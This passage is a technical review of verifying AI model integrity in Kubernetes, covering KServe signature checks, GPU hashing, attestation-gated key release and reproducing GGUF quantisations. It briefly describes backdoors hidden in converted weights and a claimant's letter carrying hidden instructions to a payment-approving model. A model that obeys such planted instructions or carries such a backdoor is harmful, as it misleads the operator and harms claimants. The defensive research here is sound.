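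A model downloaded from a registry is less protected than one mounted as an image volume, even if it has a valid Cosign signature. The storage initializer fetches the model after admission, and the pod's description contains no image reference that Kyverno would recognise as the model, so Kyverno cannot check the signature at admission.

An admission webhook could fetch the files from the storage address and verify them before admitting the pod. This leaves a check-then-use gap, because the storage initializer fetches them again later and someone could replace them in between. The webhook could write the expected digest into the pod's description, but this would help only if the storage initializer checked the download against it.

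Kliukovkin concludes from this that a platform should verify the signature at admission if the pod's description contains a reference that fixes the model's bytes. Otherwise, the program that downloads the model should verify it. He advises platform designers to put the check in the component that can tie the reference to the bytes, even if another component currently has better tools. This seems right, since even a sophisticated policy engine is of little use if the model is downloaded after the engine has finished.

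The start of the address determines the delivery path, so an engineer could avoid a signature rule for image volumes by replacing "oci+native://" with "s3://". The insurer would need another rule that refuses any InferenceService whose address doesn't start with "oci+native://". Plain "oci://" is also risky, because which of the three registry methods it uses depends on a cluster-wide setting that an administrator might later change.

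Kyverno also needs extra configuration to find the references in image volumes. An insurer with only the usual rule for container images could move its models to image volumes without Kyverno checking them.

It is unclear how many companies still download loose files. Kliukovkin calls the practice the prevailing pattern, but bases this on KServe's documentation and defaults rather than a survey. Kubeflow, a related set of tools for machine learning on Kubernetes, announced with its 26.03.1 release that OCI had become the standard for model storage in its catalogue. The problem may shrink, but many clusters will probably take years to change.

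### A check inside the downloader

In RFC 5789, a request for comments to KServe's developers, Kliukovkin proposed a check for models that remain in ordinary storage. The storage initializer would verify the model after downloading it and before the model server could start. KServe already decrypts encrypted models at this point, so the proposal adds the check to a component that already has a security role. The proposal uses the existing OMS signature format.

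With invented field names, the insurer's settings might look like this:

```
storageUri: s3://insurer-models/claims/v4
verification:
  mode: enforce
  digest: sha256:b6f2…
  signature:
    bundle: s3://insurer-models/claims/v4/model.sig
    identity: approver@insurer.example
    issuer: (the login provider's address)
    subject: claims-model-v4
```

The digest covers the manifest of the model's files. The signature policy names either the approver and login provider or a public key. It also names the model, and the version if the signed statement includes one.

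Without the name and version, an attacker who controlled the storage could substitute any other model the approver had signed:

| What the storage returns | Digest only | Signature, checking only the signer | Signature, also checking name and version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 4 with one weight altered | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Version 3, with its genuine signature | Refuse | Accept | Refuse |
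| The insurer's fraud model, with its genuine signature | Refuse | Accept | Refuse |
| Version 4, with its signature file deleted | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |

Checking the digest is enough to stop every substitution in the table, and accepting version 4 without its signature does no harm if the digest is right. But the check confirms only that the files match the digest someone entered in the settings. If an engineer enters the digest of an untested model, that model passes. The signature check would refuse it because the approver never signed it, so it makes sense to use both checks.

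A check can cover the version only if the signer recorded it. If the insurer signed every release under the plain name "claims-model", version 3 would pass a check of the signer and name. The insurer could avoid this by including the version in the signed name, as in the example.

### Enforce and warn

The proposal has two modes. In enforce mode, the storage initializer exits with an error if the check fails, so the model server never starts. The initializer also exits with an error if it can't complete the check, for example because the signature file is missing, the trusted keys are unreachable or the verification program has crashed.

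This lets an attacker who controls the storage damage a single file and thereby prevent new claims servers from starting. Kliukovkin accepts this drawback, which is probably minor because an attacker with that much control could delete the whole model anyway.

In warn mode, the server starts whatever the result of the check, and KServe reports that result in the InferenceService's status, in an event and in a metric. Like Kyverno's audit mode, warn mode provides no protection, and the proposal treats it as a stage with a time limit.

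Administrators could set a default policy for the whole cluster and a different one for each namespace. The insurer could therefore enforce the check for claims in June and for fraud detection in July. Only someone with cluster-wide permissions could change a namespace's policy, so a team could not switch its own namespace back to warn mode.

The proposal was still under review in July 2026, and it is unclear whether KServe has adopted it since. The April announcement of the previous release, *Announcing KServe v0.18* (Spolti, 2026), listed several security fixes but no model verification.

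The insurer may not have to wait, because KServe lets administrators define their own download logic through a settings object called ClusterStorageContainer. The insurer could use this to run a small program that downloads the model, verifies it with the OMS tool and exits with an error if verification fails. It would have to maintain that program itself and restrict who could edit the settings object, since anyone with edit access could replace the program and remove the check.

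### Changes after the check

In Kliukovkin's threat model, the storage and the network are hostile, while the InferenceService, the cluster's policy and control system, the machine, the container runtime and every container in the pod are trusted. An attacker who can edit the InferenceService can change the expected digest, so the insurer has to prevent that with permissions and admission rules.

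Trusting the other containers is a strong assumption, because the verified model stays in a folder that the pod's containers share. KServe gives the model server read-only access to the folder, but a malicious sidecar or an administrator with permission to run commands inside the pod might be able to write to it and replace the weights after the check.

As with Sigstore's operator, a server that crashed and restarted in the same pod would then load the altered weights unchecked. The proposal lists repeated checks, like those in the operator's sidecar mode, as future work.

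Caches create a similar problem. KServe can optionally download models to chosen groups of machines in advance, and Spolti reports that version 0.18 lets each team manage its own cache. If KServe verified the model once and recorded "s3://insurer-models/claims/v4 passed", that record would become wrong as soon as someone replaced the files at that address. Kliukovkin therefore wants any stored result to refer to the model's digest, never its address. The digest must still be computed from the copy on the machine, or a change to that copy would go unnoticed.

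Several other questions remain open:

- **Encrypted models.** The check could cover either the encrypted files or the decrypted ones. These are different guarantees, and each requires the publisher to sign at a different stage.
- **Moving revisions.** A Hugging Face address can refer to a revision that changes. A pinned digest would then refuse a legitimate update until someone changed the settings.
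- **Old versions.** The proposal does not yet say how to require a recent model when the signed statement contains no version, which leaves room for a rollback attack.
- **Registry downloads.** The proposal leaves the oci+fetch:// method for later, although no admission check can cover it.

One advantage of the design is that KServe can apply the right list of signers for the service it is starting, whereas a general-purpose tool has to rely on labels to identify the service.

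### How long delivery takes

A check that greatly slowed deployment would tempt staff to turn it off. Kliukovkin measured delivery times on one rented Amazon server with 8 virtual processors, 32 gigabytes of memory and a disk limited to 125 mebibytes a second. The image registry and a storage service ran on the same server, so internet speed did not affect the results.

He used artefacts of 2, 14 and 140 gigabytes. These match the sizes of language models with about 1, 7 and 70 billion parameters (the individual numbers in a model's weights) at 2 bytes each. Each artefact contained a tiny working model and a large amount of random data. He ran each test ten times, or five times at 140 gigabytes, and reported the median time until the server made its first prediction:

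| Path | Start | 2 GB | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image volume | First | 38.6 s | 443.4 s | 4,585.5 s |
| Image volume | Later | 11.5 s | 11.4 s | 11.7 s |
| Modelcar | First | 59.6 s | 363.3 s | 4,603.0 s |
| Modelcar | Later | 15.4 s | 15.2 s | 15.8 s |
| Storage service | First | 39.6 s | 137.8 s | 2,318.8 s |
| Storage service | Later | 30.0 s | 128.4 s | 2,441.6 s |

Once the machine had a cached copy, the largest model started in 11.7 seconds from an image volume. It took 2,441.6 seconds (40.7 minutes) from the storage service, because the storage initializer downloaded everything again. The difference matters most when the insurer adds claims servers to handle a sudden rise in traffic.

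The first start was slower with images because the container runtime writes the data twice, first saving the downloaded package to disk and then unpacking it, while the storage initializer writes it once. At 140 gigabytes, the image volume was faster overall by the second start, with the two starts taking 4,597 seconds in total, compared with 4,760 for the storage service. At 14 gigabytes, it took four starts to become faster overall.

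The cached image takes up about as much disk space as the model and stays on the machine for later pods. With the storage service, each running pod has its own copy, so four claims servers on one machine would need 560 gigabytes for a 140-gigabyte model.

The storage initializer also ran out of memory during the largest downloads, and Kubernetes kept stopping it until Kliukovkin quadrupled its memory limit. Anyone who adds verification to the same container should probably test it with the largest model in use.

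### The cost of hashing

In a separate test, Kliukovkin compared two ways of computing SHA-256 digests. The program could hash the data as it arrived, or it could finish the download and then read everything back from disk:

| Method | 2 GB | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download only | 1.4 s | 190.3 s | 2,220.4 s |
| Hash during the download | 2.3 s | 190.4 s | 2,219.8 s |
| Hash afterwards | 3.3 s | 203.6 s | 3,406.8 s |

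At 140 gigabytes, hashing during the download changed the time by less than 0.1%, while a separate pass afterwards added 53.4%. At 14 gigabytes, the separate pass added only 7%, because the server could keep the whole file in its 32 gigabytes of memory instead of rereading it from disk. The 2-gigabyte times are too short for a useful comparison.

The slow disk explains most of the 53.4%. The separate pass added 1,186 seconds, and reading 140 gigabytes at about 131 megabytes a second accounts for around 1,070 of them. On a disk that reads 2 gigabytes a second, the same pass could take as little as 70 seconds if the processor kept up. That would add 5% to a download that took 1,400 seconds over an ordinary network.

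The result for hashing during the download also depends on download speed. The test ran at about 63 megabytes a second, which leaves a processor plenty of time to hash each piece before the next arrives. On a cluster with a much faster network and disks, data could arrive faster than one processor core can hash it, so the check would slow the download. Hashing during the download still looks like the better design for most companies. It has a small drawback, which is that it checks the bytes as they arrive and not the saved copy, so it would miss an error in writing to disk.

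These tests measured only the digests. Kliukovkin did not time the signature check, which can involve calls to outside services but should not depend on the model's size. He also did not measure the oci+fetch:// path, several machines downloading at once, or the time a real language model takes to load onto an AI chip. The storage-service times at 140 gigabytes varied more than the others, partly because of the memory problem. Since he wrote the proposal and the new delivery methods, it helps that he published the test program and raw data for others to check.

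### Sentry: hashing on the graphics processor

Large models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), so a model that passed a check during download still has to be copied from disk to GPU memory. Two papers from October 2025 propose checking the model on the GPU.

*Sentry*, by Andrew Gan and Zahra Ghodsi of Purdue University, verifies the weights after they reach GPU memory. This suits servers that use NVIDIA's GPUDirect, which can load a model directly from storage into the GPU, because a conventional check would have to route the model through the main processor's memory.

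Ordinary SHA-256 processes a file in order, because each step needs the result of the previous one. That wastes a GPU, which is fast because it does thousands of calculations at once. Sentry therefore uses a Merkle tree:

1. It divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes many blocks at the same time.
2. It joins the resulting digests in pairs and hashes each pair.
3. It repeats this until one digest remains.
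4. It compares that digest with the signed one and verifies the signature.

The largest model in the tests, GPT2-XL, took up 8.6 gigabytes, or about a million blocks. Each round of step 2 halves the number of digests, so about 20 rounds leave a single digest.

A model's layers are usually scattered around GPU memory. Gan and Ghodsi tried three ways of hashing them. Copying the layers into one continuous area doubled the memory needed. Reading them in place was usually fastest and needed only 54 megabytes of extra memory for GPT2-XL. Hashing each layer separately was slower, but the separate digests can show which layers changed, which is useful if a company retrains only part of a model.

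Sentry also supports lattice hashing, which adds the blocks' digests together instead of arranging them in a tree. In a toy version that keeps only the remainder after dividing by 16, digests of 5, 9 and 12 add up to 26, which leaves 10. If the middle block changes and its digest becomes 3, the program can compute the new total as 10 − 9 + 3 = 4 without rereading the other two blocks. For a model, Sentry includes each block's position when hashing it, because otherwise someone could reorder the blocks without changing the total. Order does not matter for training data, so Sentry can verify a dataset even when the training program shuffles it.

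*Sentry* hashed models on a graphics card up to 269 times faster than on the main processor. The largest speedup was for GPT2-XL with SHA-3, a newer hashing method. With SHA-256, which OMS uses by default, the speedup on the same card was smaller, between 1.1 and 30 times, because modern processors have special instructions for SHA-256. An A100, a data-centre GPU, reached about 52 times on GPT2-XL.

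GPT2-XL has 1.6 billion parameters, far fewer than many current models. The software runs only on NVIDIA GPUs, and the tests used GPUDirect in a compatibility mode that still passed data through the main processor's memory. The results therefore do not show how much time Sentry would save on a 140-gigabyte model, especially if reading from disk were the slowest step.

An attacker could swap the weights on disk, make the server reload them and then restore the originals. The Sigstore operator's rechecks can miss this, but Sentry would catch it by hashing the altered weights in GPU memory as the server loaded them. However, Sentry depends on the security of the machine that runs the check, so an intruder who controlled the claims server could turn the check off.

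It also could not use NVIDIA's published OMS signatures as they are, because they cover file digests and Sentry computes a tree digest of the weights in memory. The publisher would have to sign that digest as well. The settings and tokeniser files are not part of the weights, so they would still need an ordinary check.

### Intel's design for GPU verification

In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) of Intel Labs begin with the problem that an attacker could alter a model after it is checked on the main processor but before it is used on the GPU. The attacker would need access to GPU memory or to the connection between the two processors. The researchers also use Merkle trees, but they wrote their software with SYCL, a programming standard meant to work on GPUs from different makers.

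The paper proposes combining this with Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), a hardware feature that isolates a virtual machine from the rest of the server and can produce signed evidence of what the virtual machine is running. A planned extension, TDX Connect, would bring the GPU inside the same protected area. The current software includes faster hashing, but the paper lists hardware attestation and tamper-proof verification as future capabilities.

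Spoczynski and Melara say that verifying a 100-gigabyte model would take seconds instead of minutes, but they give no measured times to support this. Their estimates for the CPU are also inconsistent. They estimate several minutes for a 100-gigabyte model, but 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each. The second estimate implies a rate of 1.4 to 2.8 gigabytes a second, at which 100 gigabytes would take about 36 to 72 seconds.

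The sample code does not yet solve the problem that motivates the design. It reads the model file, hashes it on the GPU and then loads the model from disk again, so someone could replace the file between the two reads. As printed, the code also marks a model as verified without comparing its digest with an expected value, unless the caller supplies the signers' keys. A real deployment check would have to hash the same copy of the model that will be run, and stop if there is no signed digest to compare.

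That is harder for a model that does not fit on one GPU. The paper's method for such models loads one piece, hashes it and frees the memory for the next. By the end, most of the verified data is no longer on the GPU, so the server has to load it again before using it. The paper also describes splitting a model across several GPUs, each of which hashes its own part. This would avoid the second load if each GPU kept its part in memory after the check.

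## Weight Custody Manifest: releasing the decryption key only to an approved server

Whoever runs a server can switch off its signature check. An insurer that installed the check to protect itself has little reason to switch it off, but a company whose model runs on someone else's machines cannot rely on the check staying on. Suppose an AI developer licenses a fraud-detection model to the insurer. The insurer won't send its customers' claims to an outside service, so the developer has to hand over the weights. Under the contract, the insurer may run the weights only in the developer's serving software and may not copy them. Once the files are on the insurer's disks, the developer has no technical means of enforcing these terms.

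Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) is an open standard for encrypting model weights and releasing the decryption key only to a server that can prove it runs approved software on approved hardware. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, quotes Imran Siddique of OPAQUE, the company behind the standard, as saying that "WCM protects the model from the customer." OPAQUE released WCM in September 2026, and it is still a developer preview.

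### Trusted execution environments

Encryption protects a file on disk and during download, but an ordinary server must decrypt the file into memory before using it. The server's administrator, or an intruder with the same rights, can copy that memory.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from all other software, including the operating system that the administrator controls. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, a vendor's introduction, describes two protections. The processor blocks other programs from accessing the data inside the chip. It also uses a temporary key to encrypt whatever the protected program stores in main memory, so an administrator who copies that memory gets only encrypted data.

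Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine in this way. Large models also need a protected GPU and a protected connection to it. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) warns that if any part of that path is unprotected, someone who controls the host machine may be able to read or change the decrypted weights.

### Remote attestation

The developer cannot see from its own office whether the insurer's server has a TEE, or what is running inside it. Remote attestation lets the hardware supply evidence of both:

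1. As the protected environment starts, the hardware computes a digest of the software that it loads. This digest is called a measurement.
2. The chip signs a report containing the measurement, using a private key that ordinary software cannot read.
3. The developer checks the signature with a certificate from the chip's maker, which confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip.

This reverses the signature check in a deployment gate, because the server provides the signature and the model's owner decides whether to accept it.

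Confidential AI contrasts attestation with a simpler way to hand out secrets in Kubernetes. A pod presents its service account to a secrets broker, which returns the secrets that account is allowed to access. The broker relies on the cluster's control system to assign accounts properly. The insurer's administrators run that system, so they could assign the authorized account to a program that copies the weights. With attestation, they would also have to produce a signed report with the expected measurement.

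### How the server gets the key

A WCM manifest identifies the model's weights and sets conditions for unlocking them. For the fraud model, with invented values and simplified field names, it might contain:

```
model: fraud-model v2, digest 3ac9…
accepted measurements: d41a…
required evidence: CPU and GPU
signatures: developer, custodian
```

The custodian runs the key broker, a service that holds the decryption key and controls who gets it. If the insurer ran the broker on an ordinary server, its administrators could probably take the key, so the developer would want to run the broker itself or choose an outside company to do so.

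The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, an article by Siddique, describes the exchange that follows when the insurer starts the serving software:

1. The server asks the broker for a challenge, a new random value that works only once.
2. The server generates a temporary key pair for receiving the model key.
3. The hardware signs a report that ties together the challenge, the software's measurement and the temporary public key. If the manifest requires it, the GPU supplies evidence too.
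4. The broker verifies the signatures and certificates, confirms that the challenge is fresh and checks whether anyone has revoked the credentials involved. It also checks that the measurement is on the manifest's list.
5. If everything passes, the broker encrypts the model key with the server's temporary public key and sends it.
6. The server recovers the model key with its temporary private key, decrypts the weights and starts.

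To illustrate step 5 with toy RSA numbers, suppose the server's public key is (3, 33), its private key is 7 and the model key is 4. The broker computes 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. An administrator who intercepts the message sees only 31. The server computes 31⁷, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4, which is the model key.

The administrator might instead replace the server's temporary public key before the report reaches the broker, but this fails because the hardware's signature covers the original key. The challenge prevents the administrator from recording a good report today and sending it again next month from a server running other software.

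### One changed measurement

WCM's developers publish a small example that anyone can run. It creates a manifest, signs it with the developer's and custodian's keys, and registers it with the broker. It then makes two requests, each with a fresh challenge. When Siddique ran it, the broker released the key for the first request, which had the approved measurement. The broker refused the second, which had a different measurement to represent modified serving software, and gave the reason "measurement not in accepted_measurements".

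For the fraud model, the broker's decisions might look like this:

| What the insurer's server sends | Broker's decision |
|---|---|
| Measurement d41a… and a fresh challenge | Release the key |
| Measurement 77b0…, after a routine security patch | Withhold it |
| Measurement 5e12…, after someone added a function that copies out the weights | Withhold it |
| Measurement d41a…, in a report recorded last month | Withhold it, because the challenge is old |
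| Measurement d41a…, signed with a key that no chip maker has certified | Withhold it |

The broker refuses the key to a server with the patch just as it does to one with the copying function, because neither measurement is on the list. If the insurer installs the patch on Monday and the developer approves its measurement on Thursday, no restarted server can run the fraud model for three days. As in a planned key rotation, the developer should add the new measurement before the insurer installs the patch and remove the old one afterwards. Each change requires a new signed manifest at the broker.

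The insurer might try to avoid the wait by writing its own manifest that lists 77b0…. The broker would ignore that manifest even if its signatures were valid, because it uses only the manifest whose identity it has stored.

An approved measurement shows only which software is running. If the developer approves serving software with a hidden export function, the server will pass every check and can still send out the weights, so someone has to read the code before the developer approves it. It also helps if two people who build the same source get identical files, because a reviewer can then confirm that a measurement belongs to the code they read. Pogorelec reports that, according to OPAQUE, two independent builds of WCM's own software kit matched across 5,948 files.

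### Renewal and withdrawal

WCM requires a server to renew its permission at set intervals, because a server that passes the check once may not qualify later. If it misses a renewal, it must stop serving the model and wipe the key. Microsoft recommends much the same arrangement, which it calls a renewable lease.

Suppose the fraud model's permission lasts an hour:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | The broker releases the key |
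| 09:10 | The developer finds that the approved software leaks weights and withdraws permission |
| 10:00 | The broker refuses to renew, and the server has to stop and wipe the key |

The leaking server runs for another 50 minutes after the withdrawal. Renewal every five minutes would cut this to five minutes at most, but it would make outages more likely, as short expiry dates do in TUF.

Withdrawal does not by itself stop a server that already has the key. The broker cannot reach into the server's memory, so it relies on the approved software to carry out the shutdown. The software also needs a clock that the insurer cannot hold back, or the hour might never end. Wiping the key does not erase the decrypted weights, so the server must also erase those or shut down the whole protected environment.

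The Agentic AI Foundation article acknowledges part of this problem. WCM's Python code can mark a permission as expired, but that does not prove the key has gone from memory. Developers have to connect the expiry to the program that serves the model, and nothing can recall weights that somebody has already copied out.

Servers without a network connection are even harder to protect. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns that running AI locally can expose models to attackers, and that working offline can delay patches and oversight. Microsoft says disconnected sites cannot depend on live revocation and must verify and enforce the rules themselves. If the insurer had an isolated site that connected once a month, a permission would have to last at least a month, and a thief who took over the server might have that long to use it. Microsoft advises postponing risky operations if the hardware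 cannot protect the assets and supply acceptable evidence.

### Key release and signature gates

| | Signature gate | Weight Custody Manifest |
|---|---|---|
| Protects | The insurer that runs the model | The developer that owns the weights |
| Against | Altered models and models from unapproved signers | Customers or intruders who copy the weights or run them in other software |
| What it checks | The model's files and signer | The server's hardware and software |
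| If someone removes the check from the server | Any model can start | The measurement changes and the weights stay encrypted |

The insurer still needs its gate when it uses WCM. Withholding the key stops the fraud model from running on unapproved servers, but it doesn't stop an attacker from loading a different, unencrypted model onto the insurer's server, because that model needs no key.

The two checks work well together, though. The developer could build a signature check into the serving software before approving its measurement. An administrator who removed the check would change the measurement, and the broker would refuse to release the key. At least for this model, the administrator could no longer run the weights without the signature check.

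Microsoft also recommends requiring both attestation, as evidence that the server can be trusted, and provenance, as evidence that the model and other files the server loads can be trusted. Both are needed because an approved server can load a poisoned model, and a genuine model can run on a server that an intruder controls.

### Why encrypted weights need an integrity check

Encryption hides the weights, but some methods let an attacker change them without reading them. In one simple method, the program compares each bit of the data with a bit of a secret key and writes 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. Suppose a weight is 6, or 0110 in binary, and the key bits are 1011. The encrypted weight is 1101. An attacker who knows neither the weight nor the key can flip the first encrypted bit to get 0101, which decrypts to 1110, or 14.

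Authenticated encryption prevents this by adding a check value that only someone with the key can compute. But it does not establish who approved the model. An employee with the key could encrypt an untested model, and it would decrypt without error. An attacker who controlled the storage could also put back an older version that the developer had encrypted with the same key.

KServe has this gap. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* reports that KServe's developers have merged a feature that lets its storage initializer, which downloads models for the server, recognise an encrypted model and decrypt it inside a TEE. The paper describes the signature check proposed for the downloader as the missing counterpart to this feature. Encryption controls who can read the model, while a signature would show whether the operator approved it. It would also be worth testing what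 happens if an attacker replaces the encrypted file with an unencrypted one, because a program that decrypts only the files it recognises as encrypted might load the replacement as an ordinary model.

WCM is better suited to this because its manifest names the weights as well as the software. It also has an optional link to OMS, so the insurer could verify the developer's signature on the same weights that the key decrypts. The insurer should insist on this option, because the rest of the scheme protects the developer and does little to reassure the insurer about what is in the encrypted file.

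### Atlas: attestation during training

A server's attestation does not cover the machine that trained the model. Microsoft therefore treats the build system as another server that has to supply evidence. *Atlas*, a research framework from Intel Labs, shows how this could work for training:

1. A program beside the training job computes digests of everything that goes in, such as the dataset and the starting model.
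2. The training code runs inside a TEE, which records what hardware and software it used.
3. At the end, the program signs a record of the inputs, the process and the finished model with a key generated in the TEE.
4. The record includes the digest of each input's own record, so a verifier can follow the chain back to the original data.
5. A public log, based on Sigstore's Rekor, stores the records and the digests of known good files.

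Before a later job uses the model, Atlas checks the signatures and digests, then the evidence from the TEE, and finally the chain of earlier steps. If the insurer hired a cloud company to train its claims model, these checks could reveal that the company had skipped a step or swapped the dataset, but not that the original dataset was bad.

Atlas is designed to guard against training companies, model hubs and dishonest producers, and it treats the model's users as trusted, whereas WCM is designed to guard against those users. Like WCM, Atlas can encrypt the finished model, but its main purpose is to show how the model was made.

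The added work slowed training by less than 8% in preliminary tests, which involved adapting BERT, an older language model, and a search-ranking system built on models with about 2 billion parameters. It is unclear whether the slowdown would stay this small for a model that trains on thousands of GPUs. The prototype's TEE covered the main processor, and the paper lists attestation for GPUs as a remaining difficulty.

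### What the public tests leave out

WCM's public demonstration shows the broker releasing and withholding a key, and it runs without special hardware. A single ordinary Python program contains both the broker and the server and generates fake attestation reports. The key is a placeholder, and the program loads no weights.

The public test suite has the same limitation. All 91 tests pass, but they use invented certificates in place of the chip makers' and skip the cryptographic check on GPU evidence. They test whether the code makes the right decision when it receives a particular report, not whether an administrator can read the weights on a real server. Siddique describes the suite as a self-test, not an independent certification.

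OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on real hardware, including an NVIDIA H100 GPU and separate AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. That is more encouraging, but OPAQUE wrote the standard, so the developer should repeat the test on the insurer's own machines and include a request that should fail.

Hardware support is improving. In November 2026, Microsoft's *Confidential AI at rack scale* announced a technology preview of protected computing on NVIDIA's rack-sized Vera Rubin NVL72 system. This matters for models too big for one GPU, whose weights need protection on every GPU that holds part of them.

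### Weaknesses in the hardware

Researchers have broken TEEs in several ways. In a side-channel attack, an attacker uses software on the same machine to work out secrets from indirect signs, such as how long an operation takes. In a physical attack, someone with access to the machine tampers with the chips or the connections between them. Atlas does not try to stop either kind of attack.

Physical attacks are a particular problem for WCM because it is meant to protect weights from the people who own the building. A cloud customer can hope that the cloud company's guards keep strangers away from the servers, but the developer's weights are at the insurer's site, where a determined employee might have months alone with the machine.

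The worst case is the theft of a chip's signing key. The thief could write a report with the approved measurement, include their own temporary public key, and sign it on a laptop with no TEE. The broker would then send the model key to the laptop. As Pogorelec points out, a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from the chip or from someone who has extracted the key. The broker can refuse a signing key that the chip's maker has revoked, but only after somebody discovers the theft. OPAQUE refers users to the published research on physical attacks and does not claim to have solved the problem.

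A TEE also cannot stop a model from following bad instructions in the text it reads. If the insurer let a protected model approve payments, a claimant could hide an instruction in a letter, and both the server and the weights would still pass their checks. Microsoft recommends using a program outside the model to decide which actions to allow, and requiring independent approval for irreversible actions.

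## Quantised GGUF models: when the signed file is not the one that runs

A signature covers exact bytes, but many people who run an open model load a smaller copy that somebody other than the developer made. Suppose the insurer wants to summarise claimants' letters on an ordinary office server. The developer signs and publishes a 14-gigabyte model, but the insurer downloads a 5-gigabyte version from a volunteer's page on Hugging Face. The developer's signature won't match this file, whether the volunteer made an honest copy or planted a backdoor.

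### How a model shrinks

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits each. A conversion program divides them into small blocks, picks a scale for each block and replaces every weight with the nearest whole multiple of the scale. With a scale of 0.1, four weights might change like this:

| Original weight | Stored code | Weight the server uses |
|---|---|---|
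| 0.32 | 3 | 0.3 |
| −0.11 | −1 | −0.1 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.70 | −7 | −0.7 |

A 4-bit code has 16 possible values, here −8 to 7. The converted model is a little over a quarter the size of the original and usually behaves much like it.

GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a popular open-source program for running language models. Ollama, which many people use to run models on their own machines, is built on llama.cpp. A GGUF file contains the weights, the tokeniser's settings and usually a chat template, which is a short program that puts a conversation into the format the model was trained on.

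Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 Hugging Face repositories in April 2026. Developers typically release only the full-precision weights, so users rely heavily on volunteers for GGUF copies, which are unsigned.

### Can an outsider rebuild the copy?

The insurer can check a conversion by repeating it. If it converts the signed original with the same program and settings and gets a file with the same digest as the volunteer's copy, that copy is faithful. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined how often publishers disclose enough for others to repeat a conversion.

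They took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two contained no GGUF weights, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. For each, they chose one file and read only its header, the first few megabytes, where GGUF keeps its descriptive information. They then looked for four things:

- the full-precision weights that the publisher converted;
- the version of the conversion program;
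- the calibration file, if the publisher used one;
- the build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings behind the conversion program.

None of the 198 repositories had all four. The weights and any calibration file were publicly available for 148 of them, or for 111 if the repository itself had to include the full-precision weights. No repository included the build environment. Liu and Tsai also searched the model cards, which are publishers' descriptions of their models. Nineteen cards listed the llama.cpp release, but none listed the compiler, the processor type or the arithmetic setting that turned out to matter.

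The zero measures what publishers disclose. GGUF has no standard field for the build environment, so even a careful publisher's file would have failed if judged by its header alone. An outsider can also guess the missing settings, rebuild the file, and confirm the guess by checking that the digests match.

### The rebuilding trial

Liu and Tsai tried this with four repositories from bartowski, who publishes GGUF conversions on Hugging Face. They chose two files from each, one in the 4-bit format Q4_K_M and one in the 8-bit format Q8_0, and compared the weights with their own rebuilt versions:

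| Files | Matches using the model card alone | Matches with two more settings, x86 | Matches with two more settings, Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (three sizes), Q4_K_M | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3.5 (three sizes), Q8_0 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Q4_K_M | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Q8_0 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Total | 1 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

One of the added settings was the recipe, which sets how many bits to use per number in each of a model's hundreds of tensors, or tables of numbers. The label "Q4_K_M" doesn't fully specify this. The publisher had kept some Qwen3.5 tensors at 32 bits and stored others at 5, 6 or 8. Anyone can read these choices from the finished file, but the program's standard Q4_K_M option does not reproduce them.

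The other was floating-point contraction, which lets a processor do a multiplication and an addition as one operation. Suppose a computer keeps two significant digits and calculates 1.3 × 1.3 − 1.6. Rounding after each step turns 1.69 into 1.7 and gives 0.1, while rounding only at the end gives 0.09. When the conversion program compares possible scales for a block, a difference like this can change which scale it picks, and therefore the stored codes.

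The 7-billion-parameter model's 4-bit file came from an older llama.cpp release, which tailored its code to the processor of the machine that compiled it. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations, and none produced a matching file. On Arm, the two unmatched 8-bit files each differed in a single tensor. The two processor types write different codes for blocks of zeros, so the digests differed even though the weights were numerically identical.

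Someone willing to guess the environment can therefore rebuild at least three of the 198 surveyed files, but nobody has measured the true share.

Conversion is much easier to repeat than training. On the same machine, the same program produced an identical file in all ten attempts for every configuration tested. In a separate test of a newer release, Arm and x86 machines also produced matching files in all four formats when floating-point contraction was turned off. Any loss in quality was too small to distinguish from chance. A proposal to turn contraction off by default in llama.cpp was still open in September 2026.

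The calibration file is harder to reproduce. It records which weights matter most when the model reads a sample text, so the converter can round those more carefully. Liu and Tsai recomputed a published calibration file from the same text and model. All 186 entries differed slightly from the published ones, and using the new file changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. A publisher therefore has to supply the calibration file itself, not just the sample text.

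### Why a close match is not enough

If the insurer accepts any file that is nearly the same as its own rebuild, to allow for slight differences between honest conversions, a dishonest converter could hide changes in that margin. Liu and Tsai found that in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, about 2 million small, randomly placed edits could pass as ordinary differences between machines.

An attacker needs far fewer edits if they are well chosen. Liu and Tsai slightly changed the numbers for a single word, which made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistical tests detected the change. The same method failed on a sum, so it has limits, but a gate can't rely on them.

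Checking a random sample of the file doesn't help much either. A 7-billion-parameter model has about 27 million groups of 256 weights. If a converter altered 100 groups, the insurer would have to check about 810,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one. Comparing the whole file exactly is simpler and catches every edit to the weights.

### What the converter's signature proves

The volunteer could sign the GGUF file with OMS, but so could a volunteer who had planted a backdoor. The signature would show who made the copy but would not connect it to the developer's original.

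Liu and Tsai recommend that the converter sign a record of what went into the conversion. With invented values, the record for the insurer's model might contain:

```
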